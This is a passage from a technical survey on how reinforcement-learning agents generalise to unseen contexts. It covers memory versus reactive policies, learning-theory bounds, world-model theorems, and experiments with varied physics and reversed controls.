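The same pattern holds beyond guessing games. As in other POMDPs, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best memoryless policy generally has to randomise. Because the two returns are equal, both results also apply to test performance.

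Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every environment and still have a terrible expected return. Suppose an agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or switch. There is a 99% chance that it is in an environment where each switch gives a reward of 1, and a 1% chance that it is in one where each switch gives −199. Always switching is optimal with probability 99%, but its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1 per step. Switching at random half the time averages −0.5, and always staying averages 0. The expected loss from always switching grows without limit as the penalty increases.

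An agent with memory can switch once and stop switching if it is penalized. With a discount factor of 0.99, this strategy is worth about 97, compared with 0 for always staying and −100 for always switching. The proof relies on a rare mistake with a very large penalty, so it does not show that policies usually lose this much.

The best memoryless policy may even take actions that are optimal in none of the possible environments. Suppose there are two switches and two equally likely environments. In one environment, pressing the left switch earns 1 and pressing the right switch loses 2. In the other, these rewards are swapped. Pressing either switch loses 0.5 on average, so a memoryless agent should press neither, although pressing one of them is optimal in each environment. The zookeeper's option of looking through the windows is similar. A method that trains one policy for each possible environment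 and then picks among their actions would never select that option.

### Why extra randomness is not enough

Many algorithms make policies more random with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability across actions. This produces the best memoryless policy only if the rewards happen to reflect the agent's uncertainty in the right way. In a single-guess version of the guessing game, if guessing label k earns r_k, an agent with the bonus chooses k with probability proportional to exp(r_k). This matches the square-root rule, the best memoryless policy for the repeated game, only if label k is right with probability proportional to exp(2r_k).

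Ghosh and colleagues use a branching tree to show how a general-purpose bonus can fail. The agent chooses left or right at each of n levels. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom level, and an agent that ends up anywhere else returns to the top. The best memoryless policy picks a direction at random at the top and then continues in that direction to the bottom. It needs 2 descents on average, whatever the depth. An agent with memory can try one side and then the other, which takes 1.5 descents on average.

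If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at every level below the top, it needs about 5 descents to reach the goal with 10 levels and about 350 with 50 levels. But an agent that never randomises goes to the same side every time, so it misses the goal in half of the possible environments. The policy should randomise only where the agent is uncertain, but a bonus that applies equally in every state also rewards randomising where the agent is certain.

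### What the argument assumes

Whether test return equals return in the epistemic POMDP depends on the prior. Neural networks have no explicit prior, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that maintaining a posterior over environments is especially difficult when the observations are images. A wrong prior hurts some strategies more than others. Suppose the agent uses the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the right ones are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Elimination depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it still tries the labels in a best possible order and averages 0.9 wrong guesses. The square-root rule also depends on their values, and it averages 2.36 wrong guesses, which is worse than guessing each label equally often.

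The framework also measures performance over a single test episode, which favours policies that explore only as much as they need to within that episode. This weakens the case for Thompson sampling, an exploration method that picks a plausible environment at random and acts as if it were the true one, because that method is better suited to long-run learning. Exploration would be more valuable if the agent could keep its memory from one test episode to the next. A zookeeper that worked out how to read one unfamiliar map might then read the next one correctly.

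Adaptation also requires informative feedback and a chance to recover. In the guessing game, the agent can infer that a guess was wrong because the episode continues. A robot that breaks something with its first wrong action gets that feedback too late to use it. Zisselman and colleagues raise this safety concern and suggest restricting exploration at test time in domains where a wrong action can be disastrous.

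The problem arises even when training and test pictures are random samples from the same collection, and so come from the same distribution, as long as the agent still makes mistakes on new pictures.

### When the uncertainty does no harm

The effect disappears when one policy is optimal in every possible environment. For example, if all plausible labellings call a picture a shirt, the agent can guess "shirt". Being optimal in most environments is not enough, as the 199-point penalty shows.

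Small differences between contexts cause only small losses. *C-IDS* (2026) calls two contexts ε-policy invariant if the best policy for each comes within ε of the best return in the other. If every pair of possible contexts meets this condition, the agent can follow the best policy for any one of them and lose at most ε, even if it never finds out which context it is in.

Short episodes and heavy discounting also weaken the effect. When only one guess counts, the best policy chooses the most likely label, as in ordinary classification. With the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the best memoryless policy always guesses shirt when the discount factor is below about 0.47. Above that value, repeating a mistake reduces the expected return enough that randomising does better.

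More training data helps by ruling out some of the environments the agent might be in. After training in enough zoos, the zookeeper can learn to read maps well enough that following them works better than looking through windows.

### Training agents to adapt

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues extended the argument to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. They proved that the best policy needs only the current state and a belief, which weights each possible environment by how well it fits the episode so far. Their algorithm, APE-V, approximates the belief with several value functions, each estimating future returns under a different hypothesis. When a value function's prediction turns out wrong, the agent gives that function less weight.

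One test of APE-V puts the agent in a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked, and a picture whose category indicates which door that is. A reactive policy that misclassifies the picture keeps trying the same locked door. APE-V tries another door, and it often succeeded even when only one of its value functions was right about the picture.

The gains in mazes were smaller. After learning from 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 24% for a version with a single value function. After 1,000 mazes, they solved 79% and 75%, with a spread between runs of 3 or 4 percentage points. Training on five times as many mazes therefore helped far more than adaptation did. APE-V only approximates the best adaptive policy, so these results do not show how much a better method could gain, but they suggest that most failures on new mazes happened because the agents had learned too little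 from 200 examples. The improvement was also small on a standard set of simulated control tasks, which Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues attribute to data that left few competing hypotheses.

LEEP, an algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains several policies and acts more or less at random when they disagree. Zisselman and colleagues replaced it with ExpGen, which switches to a policy trained to visit as many different states as possible when the agent is uncertain. After training on 200 mazes, ExpGen solved 83% of new ones, compared with 66% for LEEP. The exploration policy transferred well because exploring is harder to memorise than a route to a goal. Its score fell by 1.7% between training and new mazes, while the score of a policy trained to reach the goal fell by 38.8%.

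Language models show a similar problem, although they do not lack memory, since their earlier answers remain in their input. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer mathematics questions in one attempt. They then allowed it five attempts, telling it only to try again. In about 70% of the cases where it failed, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Training with repeated attempts raised the success rate by up to 14%. But *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) used similar feedback and found little benefit, so it is unclear how reliably such training solves the problem.

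*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayesian argument to language models. In one toy task, the model sees one of three symbols and earns a reward for producing it three times in a row. It is trained on two of the symbols and tested on the third. A model given standard training memorised the two rewarded sequences and failed on the third symbol, while a model rewarded for abandoning failed hypotheses generalised well.

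On real mathematics problems, their method raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points over a standard algorithm, depending on the model. When they ran the standard algorithm with a limit of 32 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, the model learned to skip its reasoning and give only the final answer. It matched the training accuracy of a model with a limit of 1,024 tokens but generalised poorly to new problems.

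Other recent work examines how much experience and memory an agent needs to adapt. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) describes a method that infers a belief about unfamiliar dynamics from a short exploratory run without rewards. The method assumes that the test starts from situations that training covered. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) studies agents whose memory stays the same size however long the task lasts. Fixed-size memory can be enough in principle. In the guessing game, for example, the agent only has to remember which of the ten categories it has already tried.

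## Theorems on what a finite set of training contexts can teach

If the zookeeper can learn to read new maps by training in enough zoos, how many zoos are enough? Statistical learning theory gives a first estimate. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that the agent draws n training contexts independently from some distribution, and that it picks its policy from a finite set Π. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π in Π satisfies

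|R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)| ≤ √[(ln|Π| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)],

where the test return is the average over the whole distribution.

The proof starts with a single policy chosen in advance. Its training return is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality it differs from its expected value by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). But the agent chooses its policy after seeing the training contexts, so the training return has to be close to its expected value for all |Π| policies at once. The probability that at least one policy's return is off by more than t is at most 2|Π|exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound.

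An agent with four actions and ten possible observations has 4¹⁰ deterministic reactive policies, or about a million. With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.21 after 200 training contexts and 0.03 after 10,000. If the policy can also use the previous observation, there are about 4¹⁰⁰ policies, and the limit after 200 contexts rises to 0.60. By this measure, reactive policies have an advantage because they have fewer ways to memorise the training contexts.

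A policy can have a small gap between its training and test returns even when both are low. For example, a reactive policy in the swapped corridor does equally badly in training and at test.

The bound is also too loose for most neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million policies, so the limit is above 1, and therefore useless, until n reaches about 11 million. Networks often generalise from far fewer contexts, and this bound cannot explain why.

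Finally, the test contexts must come from the training distribution. Otherwise, the gap can grow by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any set of contexts. For the braking vehicle that trains on friction from 0.5 to 1 and is tested at 0.2, this distance is 1, so the bound allows any return, no matter how many surfaces the vehicle trained on.

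### Similar environments that are hard to learn from

The sampling bound covers the number of contexts but not the work of finding a good policy for them. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, measure this work by the number of queries the learner makes. Each query returns the reward and next state for one action. The environments come from a fixed distribution and share the same states and actions. An episode lasts H steps and earns a total reward of at most 1.

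If the environments are similar enough, learning is easy. Let ξ_r be the largest difference between two environments' rewards for the same state and action, and ξ_tr the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions. The simulation lemma, a classical result, implies that a policy's return over H steps differs between any two environments by at most H(ξ_r + ξ_tr). With 100 steps and differences of 0.0005 in each, the bound is 0.1, so a good policy for one environment is good for all of them.

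Once the differences reach about 1/H, the problem can become intractable. Malik and colleagues construct environments that otherwise look easy. They share the same deterministic dynamics and a policy that is optimal from the starting state, and the learner can solve any single environment efficiently. Even so, the number of queries needed to find a policy within ¼ of the best simple (linear) one can grow exponentially with H or with the number of features describing each state and action, whichever is smaller. Solving one environment does not help much, because it has several optimal policies and only a hidden few work in all the environments. The same problem arises when the rewards are identical and the transitions differ by about 1/H.

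With two actions and 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ action sequences. By the sampling bound, 10,000 environments are enough to keep the gap below 0.05 for every sequence. A modest number of contexts can therefore contain enough information to identify a good policy, even though searching for it remains computationally infeasible.

The problem becomes tractable again if the shared policy is near-optimal from every state, not just from the start. Malik and colleagues call this condition Strong Proximity, and the weaker one, which covers only the start, Weak Proximity. Suppose that in the building with swapped lift buttons, the lift is as fast as the stairs. Weak Proximity then holds, because taking the stairs is optimal in every context. A learner that solves each context separately will rate the lift as highly as the stairs, since one of the buttons always works. But no reactive policy can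 press the right button in every context. Strong Proximity excludes conflict states like the one in the lift, even when the best policy avoids them.

Under Strong Proximity, a simple algorithm works if the dynamics are deterministic and identical across environments. It builds a plan one action at a time. At each step it samples environments, tries every action in each, adds the reward to an estimate of the best return still available, and keeps the action with the highest average. For 50 steps, two actions, a sampling error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about two million sampled environments per step. This number is large, but it grows only polynomially with H. The rewards can differ by any amount, but the result does not cover changes in friction or controls, since these alter the dynamics.

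### Domain randomisation and memory

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) allow the dynamics to vary. Their simulator is a set of M environments, one of which matches the real world exactly. They assume that training finds the history-based policy with the highest average return across the M environments, weighted equally. They also assume that in every environment the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

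They then bound the sim-to-real gap, which is the best possible return in the real environment minus the policy's return there. Over H steps, this gap is at most on the order of

D√(M³ H log(MH)).

The loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√H. If every pair of environments differs clearly in the effect of at least one action, the total loss grows only as the cube of log H. In the general case, every policy loses at least on the order of √(DMH) in some set of environments, so growth with √H is unavoidable.

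Chen and colleagues bound the trained policy's loss by comparing it with a policy they design, so the proof does not need to describe what the trained policy does. The designed policy explores, learns about its environment and exploits what it has learned, and they show that it loses at most some amount C in every environment. Since the trained policy has the highest average return, its average loss is also at most C, so its losses across all M environments add up to at most MC. No loss can be negative, so the loss in the real environment is at most MC.

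The policy that explores needs memory. In Biedenkapp's toy example of two actions and a hidden context, an agent that remembers its rewards loses at most 1 over 1,000 steps, because it can switch after a mistake. A reactive policy averages 500 across the two contexts, so it loses at least 500 in one of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H. Their guarantee therefore does not extend to reactive policies trained with domain randomisation. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives a similar result for linear control. No fixed linear response to the current state can stabilise every system in some collections, but a controller that also uses a short history can.

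The result also assumes that the agent can leave every state. Otherwise, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, and the loss can again grow in proportion to H. With continuous parameters such as friction, the simulator will almost never draw the exact real environment, so Chen and colleagues require nearby environments to give similar returns. They then divide the main term of the bound by the probability of drawing a nearby environment.

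Under uniform sampling, that probability shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters, as *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out. If each of ten parameters has to fall within a particular tenth of its range, the probability is 10⁻¹⁰, and the bound is useless for any realistic episode. Choosing a narrower distribution helps, but requires good prior knowledge of the real system.

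### Theorems that capable agents contain world models

Chen and colleagues' agent copes with an unfamiliar environment by learning how that environment works. Two theorems support the broader claim that any agent able to handle enough changes or goals must have learned a model of its environment.

The first theorem comes from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The agent makes one decision, based on what it observes and a description of how the environment has changed. The changes include setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it, and randomly mixing such interventions. The world model is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables cause which, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally under all these changes, its decisions determine the network for every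 variable that affects its utility, except in finely tuned special cases. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate network.

An agent's decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above ½, and it normally rains with probability r. We tell the agent that, with probability q, rain has become certain, and that otherwise the weather is normal. The probability of rain is then q + (1 − q)r. If the agent starts carrying its umbrella when q reaches 0.375, this probability must equal ½ at that point, so r is 0.2. Changing other variables in the same way reveals what influences the rain.

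The second theorem, from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covers sequences of actions in one fully observed environment. Here an agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal with up to n steps of this kind, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A model is an approximation of the transition function, P(s′ | s, a). For each transition, they prove that the policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

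√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true probability. For P = ½ and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.024 when n = 1,001.

The proof again relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. We ask the agent to try it 100 times, and to use its first action to commit to either at most k successes or more than k. As we vary k, a competent agent will change its answer when k is near 70, so we can infer the probability from its choices. This doesn't work if the agent has to consider only the next state, because Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for these one-step goals need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

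### Whether the theorems cover reactive policies

Both theorems can formally apply to reactive policies. Richens and Everitt note that an agent may ignore the description of the change if it still performs well enough. But they also assume that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so a policy that responds to observations the same way after every change cannot always be optimal.

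Richens and colleagues likewise allow policies that ignore history, but such policies often cannot meet their standard. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has to visit the left end and then the right end. It must go left from the middle cell the first time and right the second time. A deterministic policy that is given only the agent's current cell and the unchanging goal cannot do both.

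Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a more general limit. For any deterministic reactive policy that is not optimal and any allowed failure rate below 1, some sufficiently long goal will push the policy past that rate. Small errors can compound. For example, a policy that succeeds 99% as often as the best one on a single task succeeds only 37% as often at completing all of 100 independent repetitions. The result is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which fixes a maximum goal length, but it makes their assumption of uniform competence look unrealistic for long goals.

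Some evidence suggests that the conclusion holds even when the assumption fails. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition function with a low average error. Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time instead, which gives an error of order 1/n + δ for the transitions that pass. But their certification algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge but not discover unknown dynamics.

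A more basic objection is that a policy can contain a model without using it. A table of the right action for every state and goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem without doing any planning, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result establishes only that the policy encodes a model. The theorem also concerns new goals in an environment whose dynamics stay the same, so it does not show that the agent could cope with new friction or reversed controls. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Failure does not prove that an agent lacks a model either, since it may have a good one and plan badly.

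### Newer theorems on memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to randomised policies, average rather than worst-case performance, and agents that do not observe the full state. One theorem measures what an agent loses by treating two histories alike. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance of following one and a 25% chance of following the other. An agent that remembers which history occurred can bet correctly on whether the event will follow 75% of the time. A reactive policy has to bet the same way after both histories, so it averages 50%, a third less than the achievable success rate. The theorem applies only to distinctions that the agent's tasks test, so an agent can safely forget anything that never affects a bet.

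Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that do not know which context they are in. Their theorem applies to a bottleneck, a state that every good policy is likely to reach and where two contexts require different actions. It does not cover conflicts that a policy can avoid, such as the one in the lift. They prove that a policy close enough to optimal in both contexts must arrive at the bottleneck with different memories in each. A reactive policy carries no such memory, so it cannot be that close to optimal in both.

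"Close enough" means losing less than about half of what one wrong action at the bottleneck would lose. An agent that reaches the bottleneck without knowing the context cannot meet this standard, because whatever it does, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the contexts. The theorem can therefore apply only to agents that can identify the context before they reach the bottleneck.

Yamin and colleagues' test environment, ForkWorld, does not allow this. A corridor leads to a fork with one arm up and the other down, and in half the contexts the up and down buttons are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals which context applies. When the researchers tried to read the context from the agents' internal activations, they did no better than chance on the first visit to the fork. On later visits, after an agent had tried an arm and come back, they succeeded at least 97% of the time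 for agents with memory, but only 50% of the time for the reactive agent.

The experiment shows that memory helps an agent recover from a wrong guess. An agent that saw a short window of recent states and actions reached the correct end 88% of the time, compared with 19% for the reactive agent and 100% for a reactive agent that was given the context. Missing information explains only part of the reactive agent's poor result, since always choosing the same button at the fork would have succeeded 50% of the time. Yamin and colleagues attribute the rest to conflicting training signals that kept the agent from settling on either arm.

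They also claim that no memoryless agent can do better than 50%. This is true of deterministic policies, but not of all randomised ones. Suppose each end is two cells from the fork, there is no time limit, and the goal is the upper end. The agent presses either button at random at the fork and in the upper arm, but always presses up in the lower arm. With normal buttons it never reaches the wrong end, so it eventually succeeds. With swapped buttons it succeeds a third of the time, so its average success rate is two-thirds.

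## Experiments that change the physics of a control task

In a physics simulator, researchers can double gravity or halve the length of a pole and leave everything else alone, so they know exactly how two contexts differ. Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library of environments for such experiments. It has 145 adjustable quantities across tasks that include balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking. 99% of them affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward.

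### A pendulum trained at one setting

Their first experiment uses the motor-driven pendulum described earlier. They trained an agent at the default settings with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Without further training, they then changed one quantity at a time, setting it to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. Changing the range of starting angles or speeds made little difference. The agent often did badly when they changed gravity, the pole's length, the simulator's timestep or the maximum speed.

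The equation of motion helps explain these results. Let θ be the pole's angle from upright and ω its angular velocity. In each timestep Δt, a torque u changes ω by

[(3g/2l) sin θ + (3/ml²) u] Δt,

where g is gravity and l and m are the pole's length and mass. The agent observes the pole's angle and velocity but not g, l or m. Holding the pole still at a given lean takes a torque of (mgl/2) sin θ, so a pole twice as long needs twice the torque. On a pole a tenth as long, the same torque produces a hundred times the acceleration, and a policy tuned to the default pole will overshoot. The agent did badly on both very short and very long poles.

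Moderate changes in pole length need not cause a serious conflict, because a policy that pushes back harder than the default pole requires can also steady a somewhat longer one. But training only on the default pole doesn't require an agent to push this hard, so much of the agent's failure is probably due to novelty.

When the maximum speed was varied instead, returns were poor below 0.7 times the default and improved abruptly above that. At the standard settings, gravity accelerates the pole by up to 15 radians per second squared and the motor by only 6, so the agent has to build up speed to get the pole past horizontal. An energy calculation shows that no policy can raise a hanging pole if the maximum speed is below about 0.62 times the default. Some of the poor returns therefore occurred because the task was impossible, a problem Benjamins and colleagues warn about.

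### One agent for many pole lengths

Training on varied physics should help an agent handle unfamiliar physics. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. Benjamins and colleagues sampled 64 pole lengths between half and one and a half times the default. They trained one general agent on all 64 without telling it the length, and a separate specialist on each. They tested every agent on the lengths it had trained on.

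The general agent's mean and median scores were both at least 30 points lower than the specialists', and it completed about 40% fewer episodes. The difference was similar but smaller on the pendulum. Every length had appeared in training, so unfamiliar lengths cannot explain the general agent's worse performance.

Conflict may not explain the general agent's problem either. Beukman and colleagues chose CartPole for their experiments partly because earlier work had found that ordinary agents generalise well there without seeing the context. If a good shared policy exists, the general agent may struggle because that policy is hard to find.

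If the agent mainly lacks information, telling it the context should help. Benjamins and colleagues tested this by adding the context to the agent's observation. When they varied the viscosity of the surroundings on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the informed agents learned faster, ended with higher returns, and failed less often in testing than the uninformed agent. On the pendulum with varying pole lengths, the information made no meaningful difference on average. The informed agents did better than the uninformed agent on some new lengths but much worse on others.

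The extra inputs can also make learning harder. In some pendulum runs, the agent never learned a useful policy when it received every context quantity, including those that stayed constant. In separate tests, the search for good training settings succeeded more reliably on some tasks when the context was hidden.

They also varied the pole length and the interval between the agent's actions together in CartPole. Both agents did fairly well within the range they had trained on, and the informed agent handled more of the long intervals. Neither reliably handled new combinations of familiar values or values outside the training range. When the researchers varied gravity and pole length together, the uninformed agent did much better, perhaps because the two effects partly cancel. In the pendulum equation, for example, the pole's motion without the motor depends only on g/l, the ratio of gravity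 to pole length.

### Reversed and swapped controls

CARL's context quantities mostly change the dynamics gradually. Benad and colleagues built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark to include contexts that conflict. Its main results cover 14 tasks, each with two context quantities. In five tasks, both are physical quantities, such as gravity and motor strength, and the contexts overlap. The other nine tasks have conflicting contexts, and most of them combine a physical quantity, such as arm length, with a switch that reverses the controls or swaps two of them.

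Benad and colleagues compared several kinds of agent:

- Domain randomisation provides the reactive policy.
- Amago is an agent with a recurrent network, so it can remember earlier events in the episode. It does not receive the context.
- Concatenation gives the policy the true context as extra inputs.
- The Decision Adapter, which Beukman and colleagues designed, uses the true context to change some of the network's weights.
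- DMA*-SH, Benad and colleagues' own method, infers the context from recent events and also uses it to change weights.

Each agent trains on 20 contexts and then faces new ones from inside and outside the training range. Averaged over all three sets, Amago scored 0.73 on both overlapping and conflicting contexts, and the context-inferring agent scored 0.76 and 0.80, compared with domain randomisation's 0.71 and 0.41. These averages mix training and test contexts, so they cannot separate conflict from novelty. The separate scores can:

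| Agent | Overlapping: training | New, in range | Out of range | Conflicting: training | New, in range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Amago | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Concatenation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Decision Adapter | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Context-inferring agent | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

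The reactive policy already does badly in training on conflicting contexts, scoring 0.44 while the best agent scores 0.84. No agent scores lower on new contexts within the training range, so 20 training contexts are enough for interpolation in these tasks.

Contexts outside the range lower every score. On overlapping tasks, all five agents lose between 0.23 and 0.25, including the two that receive the true context, so missing information is not the main cause of the reactive policy's loss there. The out-of-range contexts may be harder, or the agents' learned behaviour may not extend to them. Specialists trained on those contexts could settle the question, but the benchmark includes none.

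On conflicting tasks, the reactive policy's score drops by 0.07 between training and out-of-range contexts, while the context-inferring agent's drops by 0.11. Comparing them by this generalisation gap would be misleading, because the reactive policy has the smaller gap but scores only about half as high in out-of-range contexts.

Both settings of the control switch occur in training, so only the masses, lengths and similar quantities are new at test time. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an agent would handle reversed controls for the first time.

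### Worse than ignoring half the contexts

The averages for overlapping and conflicting contexts come from different tasks, so the tasks themselves could explain some of the difference. Two versions of one task allow a closer comparison. In both, the agent pushes a point mass across a plane towards a goal, and the mass varies. One version also varies friction, and the other reverses the controls in some contexts. On new contexts within the training range, domain randomisation scored 72 out of 100 with varying friction and 17 with reversible controls. The context-inferring agent scored 81 and 78.

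A reactive policy could score higher than 17 despite the conflict. If it learned the normal controls as well as the context-inferring agent did, always failed when they were reversed, and faced each setting half the time, it would average about 39. The conflicting training signals seem to have kept the policy from learning either setting well, as with the reactive agent in ForkWorld.

Swapping two controls hurt performance less than reversing them. Domain randomisation scored 54 on the point-mass task with swapped controls. The swap exchanges the horizontal and vertical forces, so a push with equal components in both directions has the same effect as before, and some useful actions work in both contexts. When the controls are reversed, every push goes the wrong way. Domain randomisation also did better with swapped controls on the easier version of a simulated two-joint arm task, scoring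 692 out of 1,000, compared with 582 when the controls were reversed.

### Inferring the context from recent motion

An agent can detect reversed controls by comparing what it did with what happened next. If it pushes a point mass m with force a for a time Δt, the object's velocity changes by c·a·Δt/m, where c is +1 for normal controls and −1 for reversed ones. If a push to the right makes the object accelerate to the left, c must be −1. The agent can also work out m from the size of the change. A reactive policy receives the new velocity but has no record of the old velocity or the push, so it cannot make the comparison.

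Benad and colleagues' agent learns to do this as follows:

1. It keeps a window of recent transitions. Each one records a state, the action taken and the resulting change in state.
2. A recurrent network compresses a sample of these transitions into eight numbers that represent the context.
3. A second network, called a hypernetwork, converts the eight numbers into weights for a small module called an adapter.
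4. A dynamics model uses the adapter to predict the next change in state. Prediction errors train the recurrent network, the hypernetwork and the dynamics model.
5. The policy and the network that estimates future rewards use the same adapter weights.

The window covers 24 steps in the simplest tasks and 128 in the others. At test time, the network's trained weights stay fixed, but the inferred context and the adapter weights change as new transitions arrive.

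Rewards train the rest of the policy but not the hypernetwork. A wrong estimate of whether the controls are reversed makes the policy do the opposite of what it should, so early rewards are a poor guide to the context. Prediction errors are useful from the first step. Returns fell to nearly zero when the policy's training signal also changed the shared hypernetwork.

The agent does not need to identify the context exactly. In the point-mass task, its representations were nearly identical for different masses but clearly different for normal and reversed controls. A simpler version of the method produced representations with more information about the context, but it earned less reward. Mass has only a small effect on the best action in this task, so the agent loses little by ignoring it.

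Amago has no separate dynamics model and learns from rewards how to use its memory. It raised the score on the reversible point mass from 17 to 66. But on CartPole with reversible controls it scored 668 out of 1,000, close to domain randomisation's 659 and well below the context-inferring agent's 972. A recurrent network makes it possible to infer the context, but the network may not learn to do so in training. Amago also uses a different learning algorithm and a larger network, so its scores do not isolate the effect of memory.

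In another approach, a policy trains with the true context and receives an estimate of it at test. Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) tested this on CARL tasks in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*. They measured the largest shortfall in return in any context, as a fraction of the return the same policy earned with the true context. This shortfall averaged 0.52 or 0.55, depending on network size, with estimators that used only the last four steps. It averaged 0.42 with recurrent estimators, which can also use older steps.

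The shortfall varied widely between tasks. It was only 0.03 or 0.04 when friction changed for a simulated running robot, but between 1.1 and 1.5 on the pendulum with unknown gravity and length. Pendulum returns are negative, so a shortfall of 1 means the total penalty doubled.

The estimator can also fail in situations it was not trained on. If it trains only on episodes in which the policy has the true context, its training data do not include how the policy behaves after a wrong estimate. Budhraja and colleagues therefore collected more data with the policy acting on the estimates, and randomly deleted some of the stored data after each round so that old behaviour would not dominate. Deletion reduced the average shortfall from 0.82 to 0.53 for the smaller four-step network but raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 for the larger one. They did not test a reactive policy, so their results do not show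 how much better an estimated context is than none.

### Context as an input and context that changes the weights

Even an agent that receives the true context may use it poorly. Beukman and colleagues compared several ways of using the context in a task where the agent has to keep a number x near zero. In the simplest version, x changes at the rate c·a, where a is the action and c is the context. When x is positive, the agent needs an action with the opposite sign to c. They trained agents on c = −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested them on values from −10 to 10.

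A policy without the context did badly, as expected given the conflict. Concatenation did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter did best, especially outside the training range. The networks had similar numbers of weights, so size does not explain the difference.

In the Decision Adapter, a hypernetwork turns the context into the weights of a small module between two layers of the policy. The module's output is added to its input. The context can therefore change how the network responds to the state, whereas concatenation supplies the context as an extra input.

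The distinction matters when the right action depends on the state s multiplied by the context z. As described earlier, concatenation cannot represent this product exactly when both vary continuously. Benad and colleagues prove that a hypernetwork can. The policy first splits the state into max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), and the hypernetwork then multiplies the first by z and the second by −z. The sum is

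z·max(s, 0) − z·max(−s, 0) = z·s.

Concatenation can approximate the product by fitting many flat pieces to it, but training determines those pieces only where there are data. Benad and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On their version of the task with x, concatenation scored 181 out of 200 on new contexts within the training range and 126 outside it, while the Decision Adapter scored 183 and 172. The theorem does not guarantee such a result, because it concerns what a network can represent, not what it learns.

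Irrelevant context can also degrade a policy. Beukman and colleagues gave CartPole agents extra context inputs that had no effect on the physics and were always 1 in training and 0 at test. Without these inputs, concatenation and the Decision Adapter both scored close to the maximum. Concatenation's score fell sharply as the number of irrelevant inputs grew, while the Decision Adapter scored higher with 100 of them than concatenation did with 20. The results were similar for a four-legged robot whose mass varied.

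An input that is always 1 acts as a constant offset, and training adjusts the rest of the network to it. Changing the input to 0 removes the offset. In the Decision Adapter, the irrelevant inputs affect only the generated weights, and the original signal still gets through, which probably limits the damage. But the method takes longer to train, does worse when the context is noisy, and can overfit if the training contexts are too similar.

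### Tasks where a reactive policy is enough

Gravity and motor strength vary in Benad and colleagues' Walker task, and domain randomisation performed about as well as any other method. On new contexts within the training range, it scored 909 out of 1,000, compared with 918 for the context-inferring agent, 904 for concatenation, 887 for the Decision Adapter and 849 for Amago. Domain randomisation also came close to the best scores on a task in which the agent swings a ball into a cup, where gravity and string length vary.

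Feedback likely helps reactive policies tolerate some changes in physics. A walking robot observes its joints at every step, so if a leg drops too quickly, the policy can correct it without working out whether gravity is stronger or the motor is weaker. This works as long as the same correction helps in both cases, but if the controls are reversed, the correction makes the error worse.

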